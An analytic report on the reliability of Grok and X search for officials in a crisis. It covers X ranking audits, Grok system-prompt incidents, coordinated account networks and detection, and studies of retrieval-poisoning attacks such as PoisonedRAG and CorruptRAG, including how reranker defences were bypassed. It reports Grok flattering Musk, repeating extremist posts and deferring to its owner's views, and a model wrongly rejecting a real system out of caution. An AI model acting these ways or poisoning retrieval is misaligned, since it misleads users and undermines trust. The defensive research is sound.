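A later audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), used a language model in place of people to run 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. The model chose which posts each account liked and whom it followed, according to one of 14 invented personalities. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9 per cent of the Following feed and about 18 per cent of For You, a relative increase of 23.3 per cent. The share of toxic posts was 39.2 per cent higher in For You, from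 a low base, while the share of left-leaning posts did not differ significantly. Left-leaning accounts received nearly the same increase in right-leaning posts as right-leaning accounts did, so personalisation is unlikely to explain it. However, the increase could come from For You's wider pool of authors, or from right-leaning posts being unusually popular in the weeks after Trump's election victory.

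Neither result shows that anyone at X chose the tilt. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Musk owned the company. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) used view counts on posts about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 election, and found no systematic penalty for political views or for linking to unreliable sources. But it found unexplained differences in visibility between individual accounts, including those of Trump and Kamala Harris, and warned that subtler methods could escape detection.

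These audits also examine the feed that people scroll through, whereas Grok uses a search tool. The feed can still influence any search that favours well-liked posts, because posts that X shows to more people get more likes. Nobody outside the company has measured how much this affects Grok's results.

### The boost to Musk's own posts

The best-known allegation that the owner steered the ranking concerns Musk's own account. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk was angry because a Super Bowl post by President Biden had drawn far more views than his own. According to its sources, engineers then multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk denied that his posts had received more than their normal reach and mentioned only a bug, since fixed, that had made replies too prominent.

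Other researchers happened to be recording Twitter feeds from 11 to 27 February that year. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) analysed those feeds for 376 people, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Musk's account appeared in 94 people's chronological feeds and 179 people's algorithmic feeds. Biden's, the next most widely seen account, appeared in 74 and 68 respectively. These figures fit Platformer's report better than Musk's denial, but they don't prove the boost, because Musk's was the account that participants followed most and ordinary ranking can favour a popular author.

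Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted also gained exposure, as did accounts that posted more agitating content. Once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for these and other characteristics, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones, though left-leaning accounts still lost exposure. This suggests that the ranking mostly rewarded behaviour rather than conservative politics as such. But it doesn't rule out Musk's influence, because his attention was one of the characteristics they controlled for, and he interacted with right-leaning accounts about twice as often as chance would predict.

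### When Grok's instructions changed

Steering is easier to identify in an assistant than in a ranking because an assistant's instructions are written down in a system prompt. On 23 February 2025, users who got Grok to display its system prompt found an instruction to ignore all sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI and had made the change without approval. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Of all the incidents, this is the closest to what an agency should worry about, because the instruction excluded documents and the answers would still have looked normal and included links.

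A much more conspicuous case followed on 14 May 2025, when Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3.15 that morning, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. It did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

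The published prompts proved useful within weeks, because in early July outsiders could read a new instruction for Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction, but in an apology on 12 July it blamed a change to code outside the model, which had been live for 16 hours. That code included an instruction to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, so Grok repeated the views of extremist users. Musk described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts" (quoted in Branch, 2025, *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI*).

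The letter from House Judiciary Democrats instead attributes the episode to Musk's wish for less "politically correct" answers, and quotes Grok's statement that Musk's changes had "dialed down the woke filters". That statement is poor evidence, because a model's explanation of why its developers changed it is unreliable. But the two explanations are compatible, since xAI's staff deliberately loosened Grok's instructions and the posts it read then supplied the content. An assistant that reads a hostile crowd's posts about the garrison could adopt the crowd's opinion in the same way.

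When asked for its opinion on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok 4, released the next day, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found nothing in the prompt that told the model to do it. xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and so looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis. Users noticed the behaviour because Grok displayed its searches, and they could not have found it by reading the prompt.

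In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and ranked Musk's intellect among the greatest in history. Musk said people had manipulated Grok with "adversarial prompting", and many of the replies disappeared. Such prompting explains some of the more elaborate examples, but users also got flattering answers to simple comparisons. It is still unclear whether the cause was Grok's training, its prompt or something else.

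The 2026 incidents look more like accidents or outside interference. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributes Grok's false accusations against Musk in August to prompt injection, in which outsiders plant instructions in text that the model reads. A week later, The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributed a burst of gibberish to a technical glitch. The closest 2026 parallel to a changed instruction is the America.gov chatbot's sudden refusal to discuss politics, but the government runs that chatbot, not xAI.

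Nearly all these cases became public because Grok produced absurd output that reached a large audience, so the list over-represents clumsy changes. If someone changed an assistant's prompt to give less weight to one news agency's reports from one country, the answers would still be fluent and plausible, and a user would have little reason to inspect the prompt.

### A second owner, and the reply that everyone does it

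Truth Social, Trump Media's platform, shows what happens when an owner chooses the sources but not the model. In August 2025 it launched Truth Search AI, a search assistant that ran on technology from the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity lets its business customers restrict which websites the assistant may use. Axios tested the service and found that its answers cited conservative outlets, most often Fox News, while Perplexity's public version drew on a wider range for the same questions. Perplexity said Truth Social had chosen the sources.

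The restriction did not guarantee answers the owner would like. Reporters soon found the assistant contradicting President Trump on tariffs and the 2020 election. Even friendly outlets publish inconvenient facts, and a model trained elsewhere has background knowledge from its training. Someone who owns the platform, the search and the model, as Musk does, has more control over the answers.

Every vendor chooses sources and writes instructions, so doing this is not evidence of bad faith. Google decides how to rank web pages, and every assistant a government can buy has a system prompt. But X's ranking of posts is harder for an official to check than Google's ranking of news reports, because other search engines can usually find the same reports, while no other index of X posts is as complete. Musk also has interests in subjects that officials ask about, such as whether the Starlink satellite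 service is working in a war zone.

xAI's quick corrections are a better defence, at least for ordinary users, since most of the changed instructions lasted hours or days. But 16 hours is a long time for an official who has to decide overnight whether to move staff out of the port city. That official could not learn from a public apology four days later whether the fault had affected the answer.

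### How much publication can settle

X has published far more of its ranking system than most large platforms. It first released code in March 2023, without the model's weights or several key settings. In January 2026 it released a new version built on Grok's technology, and Musk promised monthly updates, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In May, xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026) added a trained model that outsiders can run. On 13 August X published the weights it says it uses and the filters that hide posts. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it.

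Publishing the code makes it riskier for the owner to write a crude preference into it, because anyone can read it and object. Bekavac and Mayer document, for instance, that X's 2023 code multiplied an author's score by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else if the author had paid for a blue checkmark. Yet Efstratiou and colleagues examined feeds from a month before the release and found that paying subscribers gained no more exposure than unverified accounts. Either X had not yet switched the boost on or something else in the system offset it, so a reader could not have learned the boost's effect from the code alone.

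A preference can also move from the code into a trained model, where nobody can read it. The 2025 release no longer contained the explicit boost, but the ranking model still received each author's checkmark status and might have rewarded or penalised it. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running code depended on something X had withheld. The August 2026 release supplies at least one of these missing pieces, the ranking weights. Others concern labels such as "spam" and "low quality" that Grok attaches to posts and that X's filters and ranking can use. The 2025 release did not define these labels or include the prompts that produce them. Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, makes a similar point about the version built on Grok's technology. Earlier code explicitly referred to Musk's posts and to party affiliation, though Efstratiou and colleagues think those labels were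 probably for testing. A learned model could contain the same preference without any such label.

Even if X published all its code, the code alone would not show whether X runs it. Musk promised in July 2026 to open X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Comparing the live system with the published code is the right test. Reviewers with access to X's servers could record a sample of real requests, run the published code on the same inputs and compare the two lists of posts. They would need to repeat this because platforms often adjust their ranking formulas. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted in 2023 that Twitter had updated its published weights once since the release.

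For an agency using Grok, the review would also have to cover the search tool and the system prompt, because an accurate copy of the For You ranking doesn't show how either works. The prompts xAI publishes for its public products may differ from those in a government version. European regulators can already require X to explain the design of its recommender system, and vetted researchers can apply for internal data. An American official who is shown ten posts about a garrison has no comparable right, and can't tell from the posts whether anyone has changed how X selects them.

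## How coordinated accounts get a claim in front of the assistant

People outside the company can also influence which ten posts the official sees, without access to X's systems, by writing posts that the search will find. Coordinated accounts appear to belong to separate people, but somebody runs or directs them together. Suppose a hostile government has twenty of them and wants foreign officials to believe that the garrison in the port city has mutinied.

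### How one claim fills ten places

Twenty accounts are more useful to that government than one, because an official who sees ten names will tend to assume ten people. Varying the wording also helps, because a search system may discard near-identical posts, and varied posts will match more phrasings of a question. The accounts can also like, repost and answer each other, which raises the counts that some rankings use. *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), from ISD, a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, describes two networks on X in which 82 and 91 per cent of reposts came from within the network.

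Timing probably matters most. Brookings points out that during a conflict, demand for credible information exceeds supply, and false content fills the gap. This creates a data void, a question on which few documents exist, so whoever writes about it supplies the answer.

Suppose the search matches g genuine posts and c coordinated ones, and nothing in the ranking favours either kind. The coordinated accounts can then expect to fill 10 × c/(g + c) of the ten places:

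| Genuine posts that match | Places filled by 20 coordinated posts | Places filled by 200 coordinated posts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| 40 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

If only four genuine posts exist, coordinated accounts can fill at least six of the ten places. A few hours later, when 400 residents have posted, the same twenty coordinated posts would usually fill one place or none. The first answer the official gets is therefore the easiest to manipulate, and it may also be the one that prompts a decision.

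The table probably overstates how visible the witnesses' posts would be. A resident who writes that soldiers are walking down the harbour road with rifles may never use the word "mutiny", whereas an operator can choose words that officials are likely to search for. Two hundred posts is also a modest output. The larger of ISD's networks published about 900 posts a day from 23 accounts. At the same rate per account, 20 accounts would publish 200 posts in about six hours.

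### Campaigns measured in recent wars

The best-documented example of how quickly coordinated accounts can act comes from the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) identified a network of more than 50 fake X accounts, which they named PRISONBREAK. Its operators created the accounts in 2023 and left almost all of them silent until January 2025. On 23 June, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran from 11.17 a.m. to 12.18 p.m. At 12.05 p.m. one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video that seemed to show the prison gate being hit. The first genuine video of the damage that the investigators could find on X appeared at 12.06 p.m. Several international news outlets republished the fake video as real.

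The network's first post about the explosion, at 11.52, was true. Coordinated accounts can be early and correct, so spotting them doesn't show whether an event happened. The fake video was also more believable because the bombing was real. Within the next 90 minutes the accounts were telling residents that the area was safe and that they should go and free the prisoners.

Most of these calls drew almost no engagement, although one reached 46,000 views. Low readership is a common reason for playing down influence operations. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known example, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Low readership is less reassuring when an assistant reads the posts, because a post that no human has liked can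 still match an official's question. X's search appears to keep such posts for about a week.

Fittarelli and colleagues compared several explanations and judged that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran PRISONBREAK, though they could not name the agency. Part of their evidence is that the network posted the fake video during the strikes and a second, professionally edited video within an hour of their end, which suggests that its operators knew about the attack beforehand.

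ISD's two networks were smaller but drew far more views during the first month of the 2026 Iran war. The 23 accounts in the network ISD calls BRICS4CLICKS drew more than 772 million views, and the 18 in Verified4War drew more than 370 million. These figures count views rather than viewers, and ISD thinks the accounts probably inflated their own popularity. Seven Verified4War accounts shared the same image within 24 hours, with similar text saying that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. The network's most viewed post on that rumour got 16.5 million views. Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat reposted BRICS4CLICKS, but ISD found no other sign of state backing and couldn't tell whether the operators wanted money or influence.

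*From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) is more definite about a third network, attributing at least 62 accounts to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Fox News reports that 47 of them were on X. The accounts posed as people in places such as Texas, Chile and Scotland. Euronews (2026) reports that they spent months building up followers, then switched to footage of Iranian strikes once the war began. An official who checked that an account was several months old and had real followers would still have had little evidence that it was genuine.

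False posts can flood a platform without a coordinated network. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2025) examined 437 misleading X posts from the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, but did not try to establish which accounts were working together. Many of the people posting may have believed what they shared, or just wanted attention. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) found false claims from the same conflict with millions of views and no sign of moderation.

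### What a checkmark and a view count show

Twitter used to give blue checkmarks to well-known accounts after confirming who ran them. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) summarises the Commission's finding that anyone can now buy one without meaningful checks. Every Verified4War account had a paid subscription, and 82 per cent of them gained the checkmark in February or March 2026. In the India–Pakistan sample, 179 of the 437 misleading posts came from verified accounts, while only 73 carried a Community Note, X's label for user-written corrections.

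The checkmark now mainly shows that somebody paid for it. A resident of the port city who posts twice a year has little reason to buy one, but an operator who wants to look like a news agency has good reason to. An assistant that preferred verified accounts could easily push the resident out of the top ten. An account's name is no more reliable. "Times of Iran News", which Verified4War existed to promote, had changed its name 69 times since 2021.

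View counts have become less useful because X pays eligible users for engagement. In March 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had found a man in Pakistan running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI-generated war videos. The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* (2026) reports that the accounts were all renamed "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February, around the start of the war. Someone who posts for money need not care who wins. X responded with a rule that suspends users from the payment scheme for 90 days if they post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without a label. 404 Media (2026) notes that the rule doesn't stop people from posting the videos. It may reduce the profit, but it gives a government that isn't posting for money no reason to stop.

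### What account locations revealed

In November 2025, X began to show on each profile the country or region from which the account appears to operate. Within days, Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) reported that people abroad seemed to be running some prominent accounts that posed as American supporters of President Trump. According to an Associated Press report carried by TribLive, NewsGuard, a firm that tracks misinformation, traced several popular accounts that presented themselves as American to Eastern Europe, Asia or Africa. Fortune (2025) found no evidence linking the newly exposed accounts to foreign states.

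Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, studied 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. They chose half because X's data matched the claim and half because it didn't, so the sample doesn't show how common false locations are. Before X introduced location transparency, the mismatched accounts posted more misleading, scam-related and cryptocurrency content than the others but did not lean more to the left or the right, which makes many of them look more like fraudsters than foreign agents.

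Exposure reduced the mismatched accounts' posting by 13.1 per cent relative to the matched ones, and by 29.2 per cent among those apparently in Africa. Engagement per post did not measurably change. Readers may not have noticed the location, since it appears on the profile page rather than beside each post. An assistant that receives only the text of posts won't get it.

The location data also contain errors. Fortune reports that X placed the American YouTuber Hank Green in Japan, and according to Innovation Village, Bier conceded that information for older accounts might be wrong. An unexpected location may also mean that the user has moved or uses a VPN. In a country that blocks X, nearly every genuine witness on the platform uses one. If the port city is in such a country, the resident who can see the barracks may appear to be posting from the Netherlands, and an official who filtered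 out foreign accounts would discard the best source available. Human Rights Watch also warns in *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) that accurate locations expose users to repression by governments abroad.

### How investigators link accounts

Since profiles reveal so little, researchers look for accounts that behave more alike than separate people would. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, begin by counting how often each account used each item, where an item is a reposted post, a hashtag or a link. They multiply each count by

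ln(1 + N/n),

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that 10 of them shared gets a weight of 6.9, and a link that 5,000 shared gets 1.1. Two accounts that share rare links therefore look more alike than two that share popular ones. The similarity of each pair is the cosine of their lists, the same measure that retrievers use to match posts to questions. Linking the similar pairs produces a network in which coordinated accounts should form tight clusters.

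But very active accounts look alike by chance. When Silva and colleagues shuffled items randomly among accounts, the typical similarity of two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 at ten uses each to more than 0.9 at 500. They therefore compare each real pair with 100,000 simulated pairs that are just as active. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce that similarity less than 1 per cent of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90 per cent of the time for the busier pair.

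They tested the method on nine operations for which a platform had already identified the accounts. The usual measure of accuracy, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen operation account ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75. It was almost perfect on one Venezuelan operation but scored 0.34 on an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing. These scores exclude accounts that had posted too little to assess, including about half of the 9,822 operation accounts. The method probably couldn't score twenty accounts that had only just started posting about the garrison.

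Silva and colleagues ignore the time of each post, but many other methods link two accounts only if they shared the same item within a set period. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tried periods from ten seconds to a day on 14 known campaigns and found that no single period worked for all of them. Short periods produced clusters made up almost entirely of operation accounts, but hardly any clusters for some campaigns. Longer periods caught slower campaigns but also included ordinary users who had reposted the same popular content.

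Outside investigators also need time. Murray and Linvill published their report eleven days into the 2026 war, which is quick for this work, while Fittarelli and colleagues published theirs almost four months after the bombing of Evin Prison. X can act sooner because it can see data that outsiders can't, such as IP addresses. Until outsiders publish, an official using the assistant depends largely on how hard X's owner is trying to find coordinated accounts.

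### What AI-written text changes

A language model can reword every post in a campaign at almost no cost. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how this affects detection by inserting AI-written campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels into real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels during the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. Matching identical text found every copied campaign, but its AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53 once each channel used its own wording. Rewording a message doesn't change when it appears, so a detector of simultaneous posting still scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other. That detector also failed when the channels spread their posts over six hours.

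An operator who wants to fill the top ten before real witnesses post can't easily wait six hours. Timing is therefore a more useful signal in the port city than these results suggest, although real witnesses to an explosion also post within minutes of each other.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also used embeddings to compare messages by meaning. This method found every campaign whose channels each pushed the claim four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. When each channel posted only one vague message a day, the ten channels ranked most suspicious included, on average, at most one from the campaign. To catch 80 per cent of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6 per cent of ordinary channels. It wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran,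 but no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were very small, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that an automatic filter could remove one side of a conflict from the evidence.

Some researchers expect campaigns in which AI does much more than write. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep persistent identities, coordinate towards shared goals, adapt to people's reactions and need little human oversight. They present most of the harms as conditional, but *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that autonomous agents can already reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns.

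Documented use is more ordinary. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews AI companies' own abuse reports and says that apparent state actors use language models in covert influence operations, but that attackers in general mostly use them to speed up existing work. PRISONBREAK fits that description, since its operators used AI to make videos and its accounts were active at similar hours. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from people who manage many accounts with AI's help. The distinction matters less to the official than to researchers, because either kind can produce twenty differently worded posts about a mutiny.

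### Bot counts and honest campaigns

Critics reasonably distrust estimates of how many accounts are fake, because the number depends on where the analyst sets the threshold and outsiders rarely have a list of the accounts that are actually fake to check it against. *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*, by Cyabra, a company that sells this kind of analysis, puts the share at 19 per cent for the 2026 conflict. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) found 541 coordinated accounts among 1.5 million that posted about the war in late 2023. They kept only the most similar 1 in 100,000 links between accounts, and a looser cut-off would have produced more coordinated accounts.

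Much coordination is legitimate. Protesters, charities and religious groups all ask their members to post the same thing at the same time. Elmas and colleagues sorted the accounts they studied into 11 groups and checked 191 of the groups' most widely shared posts. They judged 12 misleading, all from three groups. The other groups mostly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. An assistant that discarded every coordinated post would lose both propaganda and an aid agency's appeal from the port.

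The official needs to know whether these ten posts come from people who each saw something for themselves. An estimate of how many bots are on X can't establish that. If one operator wrote 20 of the 24 posts that match the question, the assistant's answer will be badly wrong even if every other account on X is genuine.

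## What experiments on retrieval poisoning show

An attacker who gets posts about a mutiny into the official's ten places succeeds only if the model then repeats the claim. Researchers have measured how often models do this by planting false texts in a collection that an assistant searches, which is called retrieval poisoning, and then asking the questions those texts target. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions to which the assistant gives the attacker's answer.

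Published success rates for retrieval poisoning attacks range from 0 to 100 per cent. Some of this variation reflects differences between models, but much of it comes from researchers' assumptions about the attack, such as how many texts the attacker could plant and whether other texts competed with them.

### The two conditions a planted text must meet

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out the problem in the form that later studies have built on. An attacker picks a question Q and a false answer R, then writes a text P. The retriever must rank P among the k texts most similar to the question, out of the clean collection D and all the planted texts Γ:

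P ∈ top-k(Q, D ∪ Γ).

This is the retrieval condition. The generation condition is that the model gives the false answer when P is the only text in its prompt:

LLM(Q, P) = R.

A text that persuades the model on its own is also more likely to persuade it when other texts are present.

A poisoned text must rank highly enough to be retrieved and must lead the model to give the false answer, and these two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will rank near the top but contains no false answer, and such texts succeeded only 3 per cent of the time. A persuasive false paragraph may not rank highly enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition. GPT-4 wrote the persuasive part, which was about 30 words long, usually in one or two attempts.

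The main test was "black-box", meaning that the attacker could not read the collection, inspect the retriever or the model, or send either of them a question. A government attacking an assistant built on Grok would have an easier task, because anyone can question the public version and see which posts it cites.

The default collection held 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia and came with Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with short factual answers and planted five texts for each. For each question, the retriever passed five passages to Google's PaLM 2, which gave the attacker's answer 97 per cent of the time. On two other collections, the rates were 99 and 91 per cent. Seven other models, including GPT-4 and versions of LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, gave it for 88 to 97 per cent of the Natural Questions targets.

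These rates are less surprising given that there were five planted texts and the model received only five passages. About 96 per cent of those passages were false, so the model had almost nothing else to answer from. The result mainly shows that the retrieval condition is easy to meet. Millions of clean passages offered little protection because hardly any of them were about the question.

When the retriever passed 50 passages instead of five, the attack's success rate on one of the other collections fell from 99 to 41 per cent. It still succeeded that often even though only about a tenth of the passages were false.

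The planted texts did not change the answers to any of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and the system retrieved a planted text for only about three of them. A ministry that tested its assistant on ordinary questions would probably have found nothing wrong.

### Why simple filters failed

Zou and colleagues tried rewording each question before the search, hoping that false texts written for the original wording would no longer match. The attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97 to 87 per cent. The retriever compares meanings as well as words, so a reworded question about a garrison still matches a false text about the garrison.

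The researchers also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Gibberish has high perplexity, so this can catch attacks that use strings of random characters. But GPT-4 had written the planted texts in ordinary prose, and a filter strict enough to catch most of them also rejected many clean passages. Removing exact duplicates had no effect on the attack's success rate because the wording varied from one text to the next. All these filters rely on something odd in the wording, so they can miss a false report of a mutiny that reads like a true one.

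### One text instead of five

An attacker may not be able to supply every passage in the prompt, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), allowed only one planted text per question while still giving the model five passages. Under that limit, PoisonedRAG's black-box texts succeeded 52 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the collection. The paper's own method, CorruptRAG, succeeded 84 to 98 per cent of the time on four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

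A CorruptRAG text states the false answer and calls the true one outdated. Models tend to favour recent information, so a single text can discredit the other four retrieved passages. Adding more correct passages to the prompt reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69 to 14 per cent, but CorruptRAG's only from 97 to 80 per cent.

The equivalent in the port city would be a post claiming that the commander's statement of loyalty predates the mutiny. An honest witness might post the same thing if it were true. An assistant that ignored all such posts would miss real updates, and the main reason for giving it a live feed is to keep it up to date.

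### Whether newer models resist better

Tests published in 2026 show large differences between models but no simple decline in attack success rates. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that of 15 attacks tried on five models, 7 worked on GPT-5.3, 9 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 on Llama 4. On the older GPT-4o models, 7 or 8 worked, so the test shows no clear improvement at OpenAI, though with 15 attacks it could easily miss a modest one.

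A model's resistance also depends on the type of attack. *DenialRAG* (2026) tested eight models from four vendors and found that the most effective attack often differed from model to model. Claude's 9 out of 15 contrasts with an earlier benchmark of 13 attacks, summarised in *Architecture Matters* (2026), in which systems using Claude were markedly more resistant than others. An agency therefore can't assume that a model that resisted one set of attacks will resist another.

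The software around the model can also reduce an attack's success. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) notes that earlier work on manipulating AI answers often skipped stages that a planted text would have to survive in a real system. One of these is the reranker, a second model that reads each candidate passage alongside the question and reorders the candidates. When Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) added one to a system running Llama 3 in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6 to 34.8 per cent, and that of one version of CorruptRAG fell from 85.8 to 3.0 per cent. The reranker had no training in recognising attacks, but Yang and colleagues had attached the question to every candidate, which cancelled the advantage of planted texts that already contained it.

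Texts designed to score highly with a reranker then brought the attack's success rate back to 72.2 per cent. The rate reached 63 per cent even without access to the reranker's parameters. Reranking did offer protection, but much of it disappeared once the attacker adapted.

These models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Without the reranker, Llama 3 answered only a third of the questions correctly even before any attack, so its results are a poor guide to how a leading model would perform. *ToxicRAG* (2026), another single-document attack, was also tested only on small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and on samples of the usual collections.

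False evidence can also mislead larger models. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 97.5 per cent of a set of medium-difficulty false claims to be misinformation. After it was shown fabricated evidence that the researchers had refined over five rounds, it got only 34 per cent right. This tests the generation condition alone, because the researchers gave the model the evidence directly instead of requiring a retriever to select it.

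### Assistants that run their own searches

An assistant with live search can look for more evidence before it answers. When Zou and colleagues tested a simple agent of this kind, the success rates of their black-box attack fell to between 52 and 72 per cent.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 more recent models. They inserted false pages into real search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and counted a success when the assistant recommended the attacker's product or service. The average success rate was 13.4 per cent. That average includes crude methods, such as hiding text in a web page, which almost never worked. Pages that imitated trustworthy sources did much better on some models:

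| Model | All attacks | One fake authority | Several sources that agree | Sources that cite one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

Chen and colleagues then tested Gemini 3 Flash with different numbers of planted pages. The attack succeeded 39 per cent of the time with one page, 55 per cent with two pages from apparently different sources, and 77 per cent with three. Repeating one source or changing its position in the results made almost no difference. Twenty accounts with different names and wording would supply the kind of variety that raised the success rate.

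The models that resisted did so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noticed that the planted results might be coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. GPT-5.4 mini searched little and seems to have relied on what it had learned in training. That is a good defence for questions about established products, but it doesn't help with events that happen after training, such as a mutiny that has just begun.

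In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues asked models for add-on "skills" for AI agents and planted three sources recommending a skill that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini accepted the fake skill in 17 of 18 cases, the larger GPT-5.5 in 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But in a related test with no planted pages, Claude rejected a real agent system, OpenClaw, or its skills in 8 of 10 cases. An assistant that cautious might tell the official that there was no mutiny when there was one.

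*SafeSearch* (2025) placed one unreliable website among real search results and reached success rates of 90.5 per cent on GPT-4.1 mini and 76.8 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer rates above are lower, but they are hard to compare with these because the two studies used different questions and different definitions of success. Neither study repeats the PoisonedRAG test on a leading 2026 model, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better models.

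*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of this work, reports that follow-up searches often dilute the effect of a single planted page, but that attacks succeed significantly more often if the attacker can place an entry in the results of every search. Accounts that post about the garrison all evening, in varied wording, could plausibly do that.

Tests also need to define a successful attack carefully. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, distinguish answers that mention the attacker's claim from answers that endorse it. If the assistant tells the official that unconfirmed posts report a mutiny, the answer is accurate, but a test that only looks for the claim would count it as a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong also found that defences can cause the system to give false answers to questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. An agency that counts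 only the attacks a defence stops would miss these errors.

### Planting pages on the real web

Chen and colleagues inserted their pages directly into the search results, whereas in two field tests from October 2026, search systems had to find the pages.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) constructed 56 data voids, published one web page for each, and then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31 per cent of conditions, or 42.3 per cent excluding the least visible sites. Only 26.8 per cent of the content that the assistants used or cited carried a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference. The 31 and 42.3 per cent figures count any appearance of the page, whether or not the assistant endorsed it.

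In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented a concept and published articles about it from ordinary accounts on public platforms. Within seven days, 8 of 10 AI search services cited the articles. The researchers also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm published 13 posts across five platforms, and one service cited a post within an hour.

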